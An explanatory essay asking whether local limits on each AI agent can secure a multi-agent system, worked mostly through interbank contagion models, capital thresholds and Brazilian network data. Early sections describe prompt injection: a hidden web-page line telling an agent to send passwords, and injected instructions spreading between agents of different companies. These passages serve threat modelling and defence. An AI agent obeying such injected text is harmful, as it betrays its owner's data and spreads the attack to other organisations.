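# Can local limits on each agent secure a whole multi-agent AI system? The interbank capital result and its transfer

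## What would a local limit have to guarantee?

An AI agent is a large language model with software that lets it plan a step, carry it out with a tool, observe the result and repeat. This is roughly the definition in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, wrote for the Australian government. Under this framework, a system is multi-agent when more than one agent operates in it and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. Two agents might do this through a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a folder of files that both read and write.

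People who run agents often control them one at a time. A tool permission determines which actions an agent can take. For example, it may let an agent read a calendar but not send mail. A budget is an allowance that runs down with use. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for language-model agents, a budget covers tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), tool calls and US dollars, and a run stops once any limited amount reaches zero. An agent that hands work to another has to split its budget with it, so that the two cannot use the same allowance twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by splitting its budget, but the next release fixed this. A quota reserves a fixed share of a common resource for one agent.

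If every agent respects a limit of this kind, and its owner can work out the limit from that agent's own connections, is the whole system safe? A theorem about banks answers part of a closely related question. Detering, Meyer-Brandis and colleagues (2018) proved in *Managing Default Contagion in Inhomogeneous Financial Networks* that, under certain assumptions, capital requirements that each bank can compute essentially from its own loans are enough to keep a small shock from growing into a system-wide wave of failures. Whether anything similar holds for agents depends on what the theorem guarantees.

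The question matters most where agents belong to different owners, because nobody can inspect the whole system. Two open standards have made it easier to connect such agents. The Model Context Protocol links an agent to tools and databases. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets an agent publish a "card" with its abilities and contact details, which an agent from another vendor can read before delegating a task to it. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that over 150 organisations support the standard and that it is in production use in supply chains and financial services. Supporting a standard takes little effort, though, and Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) finds that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, marketplaces, financial firms and startups, found in mid-2026 that organisations have several agents but rarely connect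 them deliberately. A dense network of agents across many companies is therefore still partly a forecast.

Prompt injection is text that an agent is meant only to read but follows as an instruction, such as a hidden line in a web page telling it to send its owner's passwords somewhere. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours. An agent that follows such an instruction may pass it on to agents at other companies. If it does, each company sees only a small oddity of its own, perhaps an unexpected request or a strangely worded reply, and none of them sees how the instruction spread.

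### Banks, loans and capital

Banks lend to one another, so a bank that cannot repay causes losses at the banks that lent to it. A lender's exposure to a borrower is the most the lender can lose if the borrower fails. *Resilience to contagion in financial networks* (Amini, Cont and Minca, 2011) uses "exposure" in this sense and describes a bank's capital, which is what it owns minus what it owes, as its capacity to absorb losses while staying solvent. If each bank is drawn as a node and each loan as an arrow from the borrower to the lender, losses travel through the network along the arrows.

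Write $e_{j,i}$ for the exposure of bank $i$ to bank $j$, and $c_i$ for the capital of bank $i$. Some outside event ruins an initial set of banks, $D_0$. Detering and colleagues then define the set of banks that have failed by step $k$ as

$$D_k = \Big\{\, i : c_i \le \sum_{j \in D_{k-1}} e_{j,i} \Big\}.$$

A bank fails once its losses on failed debtors reach its capital. Each new failure adds to the losses of other lenders, so we reapply the rule until a step produces no new failures. This sequence of failures is called a cascade. With $n$ banks, it ends after at most $n-1$ steps, because every step before the end adds at least one failure.

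The rule assumes that a lender loses all of every loan to a failed bank. This is harsh but has some basis, because winding up a failed bank can take months or years, and a lender in distress cannot wait that long. Detering and colleagues cite the investment bank Lehman Brothers, where an auction of its bonds three weeks after default implied a recovery of only 8.625 per cent. For a milder assumption, one can multiply every exposure by $1-R$, where $R$ is the share that lenders get back.

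### Five banks, worked by hand

This example has five banks, A to E. Bank A has lent nothing to the other four. The table shows the other banks' loans and two versions of their capital that differ only for bank B.

| Lender | Loan to A | Loan to B | Loan to C | Loan to D | Capital, first run | Capital, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | – | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 6 | – | 0 | 9 | 9 |
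| D | 0 | 3 | 5 | – | 7 | 7 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

In the first run, a fraud ruins A. B loses 10 against capital of 8 and fails. C loses 4 against capital of 9 and survives, but B's failure costs it another 6, which brings its losses to 10, and it fails too. D has lost 3 on B and 5 on C, a total of 8 against capital of 7, and fails. E lost only 2 on C, but D's failure costs it another 7, a total of 9 against capital of 8, and it fails. All five banks have failed after four steps, the longest cascade possible with five banks.

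In the second run B has capital of 11. A fails, B loses 10 and has 1 left, C loses 4 and has 5 left, and the cascade is over before it has begun. Three extra units of capital in one bank have saved four. (A milder recovery assumption would have done the same job. If lenders got back a quarter of each loan, B would have lost 7.5 in the first run and survived on its original 8.)

One loan caused the trouble in the first run. B's exposure to A was larger than B's capital, so A's failure alone was enough to bring B down. Amini and colleagues call such an exposure a contagious link. In the second run, each of the four banks holds more capital than its largest loan, so there are no contagious links and no single failure can spread, whichever bank fails. This capital requirement is already a simple local rule with a guarantee for the whole system, and each bank can check it without seeing the other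 banks' books.

The guarantee is also narrow. If the fraud ruins A and B together under the second version of the capital, C loses 4 + 6 = 10, more than its capital of 9, and fails. D then loses 3 + 5 = 8, more than its capital of 7, and fails too. E fails as before, so the whole system collapses even though every bank is in full compliance.

### Resilience to small shocks

One can check every combination of initial failures among five banks but not among thousands, so Detering and colleagues base their definition on what happens to a typical large network after a small shock. They measure damage as the total importance of all the banks that have failed by the end, divided by the number of banks in the network. If every bank has importance 1, the damage is the share of banks that fail.

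A network is resilient if, for every tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, there is some $\delta > 0$ such that any shock which ruins less than a share $\delta$ of the banks causes final damage of at most $\epsilon$, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows. In other words, the final damage shrinks to zero as the initial shock does. A network is non-resilient if every shock, however small the share of banks it hits at first, causes at least some fixed amount of damage, say 20 per cent of the banks. These definitions apply in the limit of a growing network, so the five banks above are strictly neither resilient nor non-resilient and illustrate only the mechanism.

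This definition does not cover large shocks, and a network that copes well with small shocks may cope badly with large ones. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found a sharp reversal in a model where the banks have equal total claims and debts. When losses are small, the safest network spreads every bank's debts evenly over all the others, because many lenders each absorb a little. The most fragile is a ring, where each bank owes everything to one lender. Once the size or number of the shocks passes a threshold, the healthy banks' spare funds no longer cover the losses, and dense links spread the failure to every bank. Groups of banks with few claims on one another then do much better. Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, describe a similar pattern as "robust-yet-fragile", meaning that contagion may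 be unlikely but extremely widespread when it happens. A long period without contagion is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

Resilience also concerns the share of the network that fails, rather than the amount. A failure of one node in a thousand means one bank in a network of a thousand, but a thousand agents in a network of a million. A bank regulator may reasonably care about the share, but the owner of a million agents may have a fixed sum it can afford to lose.

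### Local and global knowledge

A bank has local knowledge when it knows its own exposures and capital. Global knowledge is the full table of how much each bank has lent to every other bank. For $n$ banks, that table has $n(n-1)$ possible entries, or 20 for five banks and 999,000 for a thousand.

In the five-bank example, E had lent nothing to A or B, yet A's failure ruined it in the first run because B's capital was too thin. Nobody could have seen this risk from E's books, but B's books were enough to reveal it, since they showed a loan of 10 against capital of 8. Local rules have a chance of working because the bank about to pass a failure on can often see that it is vulnerable, even when the banks further down the line cannot.

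Detering and colleagues give further reasons to want a local rule. To their knowledge, all earlier proposals for dividing the system's risk among banks required information about the complete network. A regulator might have that information, but a bank could not work out its own charge. The charge could also change because of what other banks did, which would make manipulation possible. The requirement that Detering and colleagues propose depends only on the risk that a bank takes on from its debtors, not on the risk that it poses to its lenders. In the example, B must hold more capital but A faces no requirement, even though the failures began with A. A local rule can still use a few constants that describe the whole network, which a regulator could publish, and the formula for required capital uses some.

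### Stopping the spread and capping the sum

A local limit on AI agents might serve either of two goals. The first is to keep a few agents that go wrong, through an error or an injected instruction, from turning many others wrong. This is the counterpart of resilience, and it requires something to play the part of capital, though it is far from obvious what that would be for an agent. The second is to keep the total harm done by all the agents below a figure that their owner has chosen. The two goals are easy to confuse because both fail in a cascade.

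Even banks can suffer losses without failures spreading from one to another. In the second run, A's failure still cost B 10 and C 4, but those 14 units don't count against resilience because no other bank failed. Or suppose that A stays solvent and that B, C, D and E each lose 6 on the same housing market. All four survive, no losses pass between banks, and the total loss is 24. In real crises, it is hard to separate contagion from shared losses. Amini and colleagues note that more than 370 of almost 8,000 US bank companies failed after 2007, compared with 30 from 2000 to 2004, and they interpret this as large-scale contagion. The count alone cannot show contagion, because banks that hold similar mortgages can fail in the same year without causing each other's failures.

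*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes fifty purchasing agents that work for one firm. Each may place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, and the firm tolerates 250,000 dollars of unhedged exposure over a trading day. When a supplier's price jumps, it becomes sensible for every agent to buy immediately, and every order passes its own check. If each agent placed one order at the cap, the total would be 2.5 million dollars. The price jump is a shared trigger, a single event that makes many agents act wrongly at the same time. There is no cascade to stop, because no agent has misled another.

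A flaw in a model that many agents share can have the same effect. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a monograph that applies the mathematics of financial risk to fleets of agents (many agents that act for one owner or on one task), therefore treats the two problems separately. Whether a fault spreads depends on a threshold in the network of links between agents. The shared model sets a minimum for worst-case losses that remains however large the fleet grows. Dividing the network into segments affects the spread, but only preventing the fault or removing the shared dependence changes that minimum.

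*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) illustrates the problem of the sum with two agents that share an unspent budget of 10. If each agent checks only its own spending against the full budget, each may validly spend 6, and together they spend 12. A common ledger that checks the total before each payment can prevent this. So can fixed quotas that add up to 10, although neither agent can then use what the other leaves over. With quotas, each agent's check is local again, but somebody who knows the total has to divide it first.

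Quotas like these can cap the total without stopping an attack from spreading from agent to agent. If each of the fifty purchasing agents can spend 5,000 dollars for the day and an injected instruction takes over all of them, the firm's purchases still cannot exceed 250,000 dollars. But the attacker now controls all fifty agents, and the quotas do not cover the customer records those agents may be able to read.

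## When does a small failure spread through a large network?

Whether a failure dies out depends on who has lent to whom, and nobody has an accurate record of these loans for long. Banks make and repay loans all the time, and a regulator that sees every loan inside its own country may not see those that cross the border. Ritter (2019), in *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, notes that the exact links may change daily, while the distribution of links per bank stays fairly constant. A useful theorem should therefore depend on broad statistics such as this distribution, not on the exact links.

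Mathematicians prove such theorems using random graphs, which are networks in which chance decides each link, with probabilities that match the observed statistics. In a large network, chance differences between individual links mostly average out, so almost every network drawn this way suffers about the same damage. A result about the typical draw therefore applies to both today's network and next month's, provided that both look like typical draws. An atypical network with the same statistics can collapse even if typical ones don't, and banks that choose their partners deliberately might produce one.

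Large networks also suit the definition of resilience, because the share of initial failures can become arbitrarily small only if the network grows without limit. In a network of a thousand banks, the smallest possible shock is the failure of one bank, or 0.1 per cent.

### Weights and thresholds

Detering, Meyer-Brandis and Panagiotou (2015), in *Bootstrap Percolation in Directed Inhomogeneous Random Graphs*, built the random graph behind the banking theorem. Each bank $i$ has an in-weight $w_i^-$ and an out-weight $w_i^+$. The probability of an arrow from borrower $i$ to lender $j$ is

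$$p_{i,j} = \min\{1,\; w_i^+ w_j^- / n\}.$$

A bank's in-weight therefore sets how many debtors it depends on, and its out-weight sets how many lenders depend on it. Among 1,000 banks, a borrower with out-weight 20 owes money to a lender with in-weight 5 with probability 20 × 5 / 1,000, or 10 per cent. Links form independently of one another. $W^-$ and $W^+$ denote the in-weight and out-weight of a bank picked at random. The average number of debtors per bank is close to the average in-weight times the average out-weight.

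Each bank also has a threshold $T$, the number of its debtors that must fail before it does. In the first run of the five-bank example, B had threshold 1 because its loan to A exceeded its capital. C, D and E had threshold 2. A bank that an outside shock has already ruined has threshold 0.

Loans of unequal size complicate this a little, because the order in which debtors fail can matter. A bank with capital of 5 and loans of 6, 1 and 1 fails at once if its largest debtor fails first, but only at the third failure if that debtor fails last. Detering and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the size of a loan may depend on the lender but not on the borrower. The order of failures then makes no difference on average, and the model with money behaves like a model with suitably chosen random thresholds.

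The threshold model does not involve money. The 2015 paper gives a second use for it, describing how people pass messages through a social network. This generality makes a transfer to AI agents conceivable.

### An equation for the final damage

Let $z$ be the total out-weight of all the banks that have failed by the end, divided by $n$. For a bank with in-weight $w$, each failed bank $j$ is among its debtors with probability $w_j^+ w/n$. Summing over all the failed banks gives an expected number of $wz$ failed debtors. The actual number roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean $wz$, because it is a count of many independent events that are each unlikely.

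The bank fails if this number reaches its threshold. Averaging the out-weight of the banks that fail has to give $z$ again, since that is how we defined $z$:

$$z = \mathbb{E}\big[\,W^+\; \mathbb{P}(\text{Poisson}(W^- z) \ge T)\,\big].$$

In this fixed-point equation, $z$ appears on both sides because failures both cause the cascade and result from it. Banks that fail at the start have $T=0$, which makes the probability in the equation 1. Once we know $z$, the same average without the factor $W^+$ gives the share of banks that fail.

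The equation can have several solutions, and the cascade normally stops at the smallest. Putting the out-weight of the initial failures into the right-hand side gives the out-weight that has failed after one round. Repeating this with each new result gives rising values that stop at the first solution they reach. This argument is a heuristic, but the 2015 paper turns it into a theorem by revealing the links of one failed bank at a time and approximating the process with differential equations. The theorem requires the right-hand side to cross the left cleanly at the first solution. If the two only touch, the cascade may stop there or continue.

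To see how the solutions behave, suppose that all banks have the same weights and four debtors on average. A share $q$ of them has threshold 1 and the rest have threshold 2. Since $z$ is then a fixed multiple of the share of failed banks, we can work with shares directly. If a share $s$ of all banks has failed, each bank has a Poisson number of failed debtors with mean $4s$. The table gives the share of banks that would then reach their thresholds.

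| Share of banks failed | Share that reaches its threshold, q = 20% | Share that reaches its threshold, q = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.85% | 1.23% |
| 2% | 1.78% | 2.52% |
| 5% | 5.03% | 6.66% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 14.2% |
| 50% | 64.8% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 91.0% | 91.8% |

On a graph, the first column is a diagonal line and the other two are curves that start at zero. An initial shock lifts the whole of each curve slightly. The cascade grows while its curve is above the diagonal and stops where the two first meet.

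With $q$ at 20 per cent, the curve starts at zero and stays below the diagonal until about 4.9 per cent. A shock that ruins 0.2 per cent of the banks raises the curve too little to close this gap, so the cascade ends with about 1.5 per cent of banks failed. A shock that ruins 0.3 per cent closes the gap, and the cascade continues to the next crossing, where 89 per cent of banks have failed.

When $q$ is 30 per cent, the curve rises above the diagonal as soon as it leaves zero, so there is no gap. Any shock, however small, brings down about 91 per cent of the banks.

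A network is therefore resilient if the slope of the curve at zero is below 1, because the first crossing then moves back to zero as the shock shrinks. If the slope is above 1, the first crossing stays far from zero whatever the size of the shock. The network with $q$ at 20 per cent is resilient in this sense, but three failures per thousand banks are enough to destroy it.

### Contagious links and the condition qd < 1

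The slope at zero is easy to work out when no bank has an enormous number of links. For small $z$, a bank with in-weight $w$ has at least one failed debtor with probability of about $wz$, and at least two with probability of about $(wz)^2/2$. If $w$ is 5 and $z$ is 0.001, these are 1 in 200 and 1 in 80,000. Double hits are so rare that banks with threshold 2 or more add nothing to the slope, which leaves

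$$\mathbb{E}[\,W^- W^+ ;\, T=1\,] < 1$$

as the condition for resilience. The notation means an average over all banks in which those with any other threshold count as zero. Amini and colleagues proved this result, in terms of numbers of links rather than weights, for networks in which the variance of the number of links stays finite. Only contagious links matter in such networks. If failures cannot spread along loans that exceed the lender's capital, they cannot spread far at all.

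The left-hand side works like the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of new cases that each case causes. The two weights multiply because a failure reaches a bank in proportion to its in-weight, and the bank passes it on in proportion to its out-weight. A vulnerable bank with ten times the usual number of both debtors and lenders therefore counts a hundred times as much as a typical one. Amini and colleagues show that when the average exceeds 1, contagious links connect a fixed share of the network's banks so that the failure of any one of them can bring down all the others.

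In a homogeneous network, where every node has the same weights and the mean number of links is $d$, the product $W^-W^+$ equals $d$ for every node. If one failure is enough to bring down a share $q$ of the nodes, the condition becomes

$$qd < 1.$$

In the table, $qd$ was 0.8 and then 1.2. With 20 links per node, $qd$ stays below 1 only if fewer than 5 per cent of nodes are vulnerable to a single failure.

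For a very small shock, the same calculation shows that the cascade in the homogeneous case multiplies the initial failures by $1/(1-qd)$, which is 5 when $qd$ is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. The 0.2 per cent shock above grew by a factor of 7.5, not 5, because double hits already mattered at that size. Amini and colleagues found that the general version of this formula agreed well with a simulated network of 10,000 banks in which 0.1 per cent failed at first. The multiplier rose sharply once capital fell below the critical level.

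*Sharp Transitions and Systemic Risk in Sparse Financial Networks* (Bendel, 2026) gives a more precise result for one homogeneous model. The initial shock is tiny, hitting a number of banks proportional to the logarithm of $n$. If each failure causes fewer than one further failure on average, the whole cascade stays within about the square of that logarithm, and with probability approaching 1, no bank fails from a double hit. If each failure causes more than one further failure on average, a random shock of the same size brings down a fixed share of the network.

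In Bendel's model, $q$ and $d$ also depend on each other, because every bank splits a fixed debt equally among its lenders. More lenders means smaller loans, and a lender can survive losing a small loan. Suppose each bank owes three times its capital, so that only banks with at most three lenders can bring a lender down. By Bendel's formula, each failure then causes 0.92 further failures when banks have one lender on average, 1.27 when they have three, and 0.95 when they have four. Adding links first makes the network dangerous and then safe again. Counting connections is therefore a poor way to judge the risk, and merely limiting their number is a poor way to control it.

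### Why hubs break the criterion

The argument that double hits are negligible assumed that $wz$ is small for practically every bank. That assumption fails in a heavy-tailed network, where a few hubs have so many debtors that even a tiny share of failures hits them several times.

Such networks often follow a power law, in which the density of banks with weight $w$ is proportional to $w^{-\beta}$. The variance of the weights is infinite when $\beta$ is 3 or less. The 2015 paper analyzes the case where each bank's two weights are equal, $\beta$ lies between 2 and 3, and all banks share a single threshold of at least 2. This network has no contagious links, so by the criterion above it should be safe.

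Suppose that $\beta = 2.5$, the minimum weight is 1, the threshold is 2 and the failed out-weight per bank is $z = 0.0001$. A bank with a weight above 10,000 then has at least one failed debtor on average, and at least a 26 per cent chance of having two or more, which is enough to make it fail. Only one bank in a million is that large, but these hubs have so many lenders that together they account for 0.03 of out-weight per bank in the network. A failed weight of 0.0001 therefore causes at least another 0.0079 to fail, nearly eighty times as much.

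The imbalance gets worse as the shock gets smaller. The hubs' contribution shrinks like $z^{\beta-2}$, which in this example is $\sqrt{z}$, and this is much larger than $z$ when $z$ is small. The curve therefore has infinite slope at zero, and the network is non-resilient however rare the initial failures are. With an exponent above 3 and the same thresholds, the hubs are too few and the network is always resilient.

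Amini and colleagues could not have found this effect with their model, which draws a network at random from a fixed list of link counts. Ritter explains that when the variance is infinite, almost every such draw contains banks that lend to themselves or link to the same partner more than once. Choosing each link separately, with a probability that depends on the weights, avoids the problem.

### A simulation with Brazilian numbers

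Detering and colleagues tested the effect with exponents that other researchers had estimated for the Brazilian banking system in November 2008, which were 2.132 for the number of debtors and 2.8861 for the number of lenders. Individual loans are not public, so they simulated networks with these statistics. They gave every bank a threshold of 2, which rules out contagious links, and assumed that banks rank in the same order by number of debtors as by number of lenders. Then they let a random 1 per cent of the banks fail.

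The fixed-point equation implies that 84.54 per cent of banks eventually fail in the limit of a large network. The simulations covered networks of 100 to 10,000 banks, with a hundred random draws for each size. Most results were close to the theoretical value even in small networks, and every simulated network of 500 or more banks collapsed.

This simulation alone does not prove that hubs cause the collapse. In the limit, its banks have about 18 debtors on average, and a homogeneous network with that many links and a threshold of 2 would also collapse after a 1 per cent shock, since it can withstand only about 0.16 per cent. However, the homogeneous network contains a shock of 0.1 per cent. With the Brazilian exponents, the equation gives a final damage of about 84 per cent even for a vanishing shock, so the size of the shock hardly matters.

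A second simulation replaced the thresholds with loans of random size and gave each bank slightly more capital than its largest loan, the same rule that stopped any single failure from spreading in the five-bank example. Some of the small networks now survived, presumably because capital that covers the largest loan often covers several ordinary ones. Others lost about 80 per cent of their banks, and losses this large became more common as the networks grew.

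### Are real networks that heavy-tailed?

The case against the simple criterion depends on infinite variance, but any finite list of banks has a finite variance. A hub that occurs once in a million banks would not be expected in a system of eight thousand. In practice, the objection applies if the largest banks in the system have enough links for double hits to matter, and the exponent is one way to summarise whether they do.

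Most studies of interbank markets find heavy tails. Boss, Elsinger and colleagues found power laws in Austria in *The Network Topology of the Interbank Market*, and Santos and Cont found heavy tails in both the number and the size of exposures in *The Brazilian Interbank Network Structure and Systemic Risk*. *Network topology of the Euro Area interbank market* (2025) also reports heavy tails, but in the money attached to each bank's links rather than the number of links. For several kinds of exposure, a power law with an upper cut-off, which has finite variance, also fits those data well. Forte (2020) found in *Network Topology of the Argentine Interbank Money Market* that a lognormal distribution fits the number of links better than a power law. A lognormal is very uneven but has finite variance, so the contagious-link criterion would hold in a large enough network of that kind.

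Even the Brazilian exponents are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Amini and colleagues modelled the same banking system as of June 2007, with exponents of 2.19 and 1.98. But they define the exponent by the share of banks with more than a given number of links, which makes it 1 smaller than the exponent of the density. Under the definition that Detering and colleagues use, the values would be 3.19 and 2.98. Repeating the calculation for hubs with these values puts a network without contagious links just on the safe side. Either the Brazilian network changed a great deal in seventeen months, or the two groups interpreted similar estimates differently.

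A cautious regulator would not want the system's stability to depend on the answer. In the heavy-tailed case, the system is vulnerable because a hub with thousands of debtors has the same threshold as a bank with three. The capital formula of Detering and colleagues removes this weakness by making the threshold grow with the number of debtors.

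## Which capital rule stops the spread using only a bank's own exposures?

The open question is how fast a hub's threshold must grow with its number of debtors. A threshold equal to a third of a bank's debtors would be more than enough against small shocks, because hardly any hub would fail until about a third of the system, measured by out-weight, had failed. But it would tie up a lot of capital, so Detering and colleagues looked for the slowest growth that still makes the network resilient.

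The thresholds considered, $\tau(w)$, depend only on a bank's in-weight $w$ and never fall as $w$ rises. A bank cannot look up its in-weight in its own books, but it can estimate it. Ritter shows that the most likely value is roughly the bank's number of debtors multiplied by a constant that is the same for every bank, at least if the largest banks are not too large for the size of the network. In practice, a bank can therefore set its threshold using its number of debtors.

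### The threshold theorem

Suppose that in-weights and out-weights each follow a power law from some minimum upwards, with exponents $\beta^-$ and $\beta^+$ for their densities. Both exponents are above 2, which keeps the average weights finite. Suppose also that every bank has a threshold of at least 2, so that no single failure can bring it down. Two constants then describe how dangerous the network is:

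$$\gamma_c = 2 + \frac{\beta^- - 1}{\beta^+ - 1} - \beta^-, \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{\beta^+ - 1}{\beta^+ - 2}\; w^+_{\min}\,(w^-_{\min})^{1-\gamma_c}.$$

By Theorem 3.8 of Detering and colleagues, the network is resilient in each of these cases:

- $\gamma_c < 0$, with no further condition.
- $\gamma_c = 0$, if the thresholds of large banks exceed $\alpha_c + 1$.
- $\gamma_c > 0$, if the thresholds of large banks stay above $\alpha\, w^{\gamma_c}$ for some $\alpha$ greater than $\alpha_c$.

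When the two exponents have the same value $\beta$, the formula for $\gamma_c$ reduces to $3 - \beta$. If $\beta$ is above 3, the variance is finite, $\gamma_c$ is negative, and a threshold of 2 is enough for every bank. If $\beta$ is below 3, thresholds have to grow with the number of debtors, and faster as the tail gets heavier. When the exponents differ, one can be below 3 and the other above it, so the full formula is needed to tell which case applies. Since $\gamma_c$ is always less than 1, the required threshold always grows more slowly than the number of debtors.

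The negative case agrees with Amini and colleagues' recommendation to set minimum capital against contagious links in networks with finite variance. They contrasted this with Basel II, the international bank rules of the time, which weighted each exposure by the borrower's estimated probability of default. Banks compute those probabilities with internal models that may ignore knock-on failures. The rule of Detering and colleagues depends on how many borrowers a bank has and how much it has lent them, and does not use default probabilities either.

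Two of the assumptions can be relaxed. First, some banks may have a threshold of 1, provided that contagious links alone could not sustain a cascade. If each failure causes $r$ further failures through such links on average, with $r$ below 1, then $\alpha_c$ has to rise by a factor of $1/(1-r)$. When $r$ is one half, for example, every large bank needs twice the threshold. Second, the power law needs to hold only as an upper bound for large weights. Theorem 3.12 extends the result to networks whose small banks follow some other distribution, which is useful because real data usually fit a power law only above a certain size.

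### Where the constants come from

A short calculation produces both formulas. If both minimum weights are 1, a share $w^{1-\beta^-}$ of banks has an in-weight above $w$. The calculation assumes the worst arrangement of the weights, in which banks rank in the same order by in-weight as by out-weight, so the banks that failures reach most easily also pass failures on to the most lenders. Any other pairing of the same weights does less damage, so a rule that works for this one works for all of them. Under this arrangement, a bank with in-weight $w$ has an out-weight of $w^{\kappa}$, where $\kappa = (\beta^- - 1)/(\beta^+ - 1)$.

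Now suppose that a cascade has reached a small failed out-weight of $z$ per bank. A bank with in-weight $w$ then has about $wz$ failed debtors. Give it the threshold $\alpha w^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a hub, $wz$ is a large number and chance moves the actual count only slightly away from it, so the hub fails if $wz$ is greater than $\alpha w^{\gamma}$. Solving for $w$ shows that hubs fail above

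$$w^* = \left(\frac{\alpha}{z}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

How much out-weight do these hubs have between them? Multiplying the out-weight $w^\kappa$ by the density of in-weights and adding up everything above $w^*$ gives

$$\int_{w^*}^{\infty} w^{\kappa}\,(\beta^- - 1)\,w^{-\beta^-}\,dw \;=\; C\,(w^*)^{\gamma_c - 1}, \qquad C = \frac{\beta^+ - 1}{\beta^+ - 2}.$$

This is where $\gamma_c$ comes from. The integral leaves an exponent of $1 + \kappa - \beta^-$, and $\gamma_c$ is that exponent plus 1.

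If thresholds grow exactly like $w^{\gamma_c}$, then $(w^*)^{\gamma_c-1}$ equals $z/\alpha$, and the hubs that a failed out-weight of $z$ can bring down have a total out-weight of $Cz/\alpha$. The cascade grows if this total is above $z$ and dies out if it is below $z$, which happens exactly when $\alpha$ exceeds $C$. With minimum weights of 1, $C$ is $\alpha_c$. In terms of the curve and the diagonal used earlier for the share of failed banks, the curve's slope at zero is $C/\alpha$.

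With any other growth rate $\gamma$, the failed hubs' out-weight is $C(z/\alpha)^{(1-\gamma_c)/(1-\gamma)}$. If $\gamma > \gamma_c$, the exponent is greater than 1, so the hubs contribute almost nothing for small shocks, whatever the value of $\alpha$. If $\gamma < \gamma_c$, the exponent is less than 1 and the slope at $z=0$ is infinite, so no value of $\alpha$ can make up for the slow growth.

The calculation ignored the banks below $w^*$, which could still fail by chance. The full proof uses a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a random count is far above its average, to show that their contribution vanishes compared with $z$. It treats $\gamma_c = 0$ separately because thresholds are then constant and chance matters even for hubs, so an exact sum replaces the sharp cut-off. With a constant threshold $T$, the slope is $\alpha_c/(T-1)$, which is below 1 when $T$ exceeds $\alpha_c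 + 1$.

The earlier example with both exponents at 2.5 shows the effect of the rule. There, a threshold of 2 for every bank let a failed out-weight of 0.0001 bring down at least another 0.0079. For this network $\gamma_c$ is 0.5 and $\alpha_c$ is 3, so thresholds have to grow a little faster than three times the square root of the in-weight. With $4\sqrt{w}$, the same failed out-weight brings down hubs with a total of only 0.000075, and the cascade shrinks. With $2\sqrt{w}$ the total is 0.00015, and it grows. (Under $4\sqrt{w}$, the hubs that fail have in-weights above 1.6 billion and occur about once in 64 trillion banks. The theorem concerns the limit of ever larger networks, and real ones turn out to be more forgiving.)

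### Could a bank get away with less?

A sufficient rule might require more capital than necessary, so Detering and colleagues also asked when a lower threshold must fail. Theorem 3.10 covers the case where $\gamma_c$ is positive. If banks rank in the same order by both weights, thresholds that stay below $\alpha w^{\gamma_c}$ for some $\alpha$ smaller than $\alpha_c$ leave the network non-resilient, so the constants are sharp. The slope is 1 exactly on the boundary, where the outcome depends on finer details of the threshold function.

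Real banks will not rank in exactly the same order by in-weight and by out-weight, so the result depends on whether the largest borrowers also tend to be the largest lenders. This can be measured by the share of the top 1 per cent of banks by in-weight that are also in the top 1 per cent by out-weight, and by the same share for the top 0.1 per cent, the top 0.01 per cent and so on. If the share stays above some positive number $\lambda$, the growth rate $\gamma_c$ is still necessary, and only the constant in front of it can be lower. With minimum weights of 1, thresholds below $\lambda w^{\gamma_c}$ fail and thresholds above $\alpha_c w^{\gamma_c}$ succeed. A regulator who knew exactly how the two weights depend on each other could calculate the sharp constant between $\lambda$ and $\alpha_c$.

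If the two weights are independent, the growth requirement disappears and a threshold of 2 is enough, because the average of $W^-W^+$ is finite even though each variance is infinite. Hubs are therefore dangerous because the same institutions both borrow from many banks and lend to many, not because of the heavy tail alone. One would expect this of a large bank at the centre of a market, and Detering and colleagues regard some dependence between the weights as reasonable for real financial networks. A regulator who is unsure how strong the dependence is can safely use $\alpha_c$.

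### The Brazilian numbers

The Brazilian exponents in the earlier simulation come from *Network Structure and Systemic Risk in Banking Systems*, by Cont, Moussa and Santos. They had a complete record of exposures from the Brazilian central bank for six dates in 2007 and 2008. After they merged institutions with the same owners, the network had about 125 members. Putting their estimates for five of the dates into the formula produces all three cases of the theorem.

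| Date | Exponent for debtors | Exponent for lenders | $\gamma_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | 2.71 | 3.42 | about 0 |
| March 2008 | 2.21 | 3.40 | 0.30 |
| June 2008 | 3.36 | 2.91 | –0.13 |
| September 2008 | 2.16 | 2.43 | 0.65 |
| November 2008 | 2.13 | 2.89 | 0.47 |

Most of the movement in $\gamma_c$ is probably noise from fitting a tail to a small number of large banks, rather than a change in the network. Cont and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions of links at consecutive dates, and the exponents have standard errors of about 0.4 to 0.6.

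For the remaining date, June 2007, they report 2.19 and 1.98, the values that Amini and colleagues used. The two groups of theorists therefore used the same estimates and disagreed only because they defined the exponent differently. If Amini and colleagues' definition were right for these estimates, $\gamma_c$ for November 2008 would be –0.39 and a threshold of 2 would be enough.

The sample is small, but the data favour the other definition, the heavy-tailed interpretation on which Detering and colleagues rely. In November 2008, about 5 per cent of institutions had 31 or more debtors. The fitted power law starts at 5 debtors, so if Amini and colleagues were right, no more than about 2 per cent could have had that many.

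Their calculation uses the November 2008 values of 2.132 and 2.8861, with both minimum weights set to 1:

$$\gamma_c = 2 + \frac{1.132}{1.8861} - 2.132 \approx 0.468, \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{1.8861}{0.8861} \approx 2.13.$$

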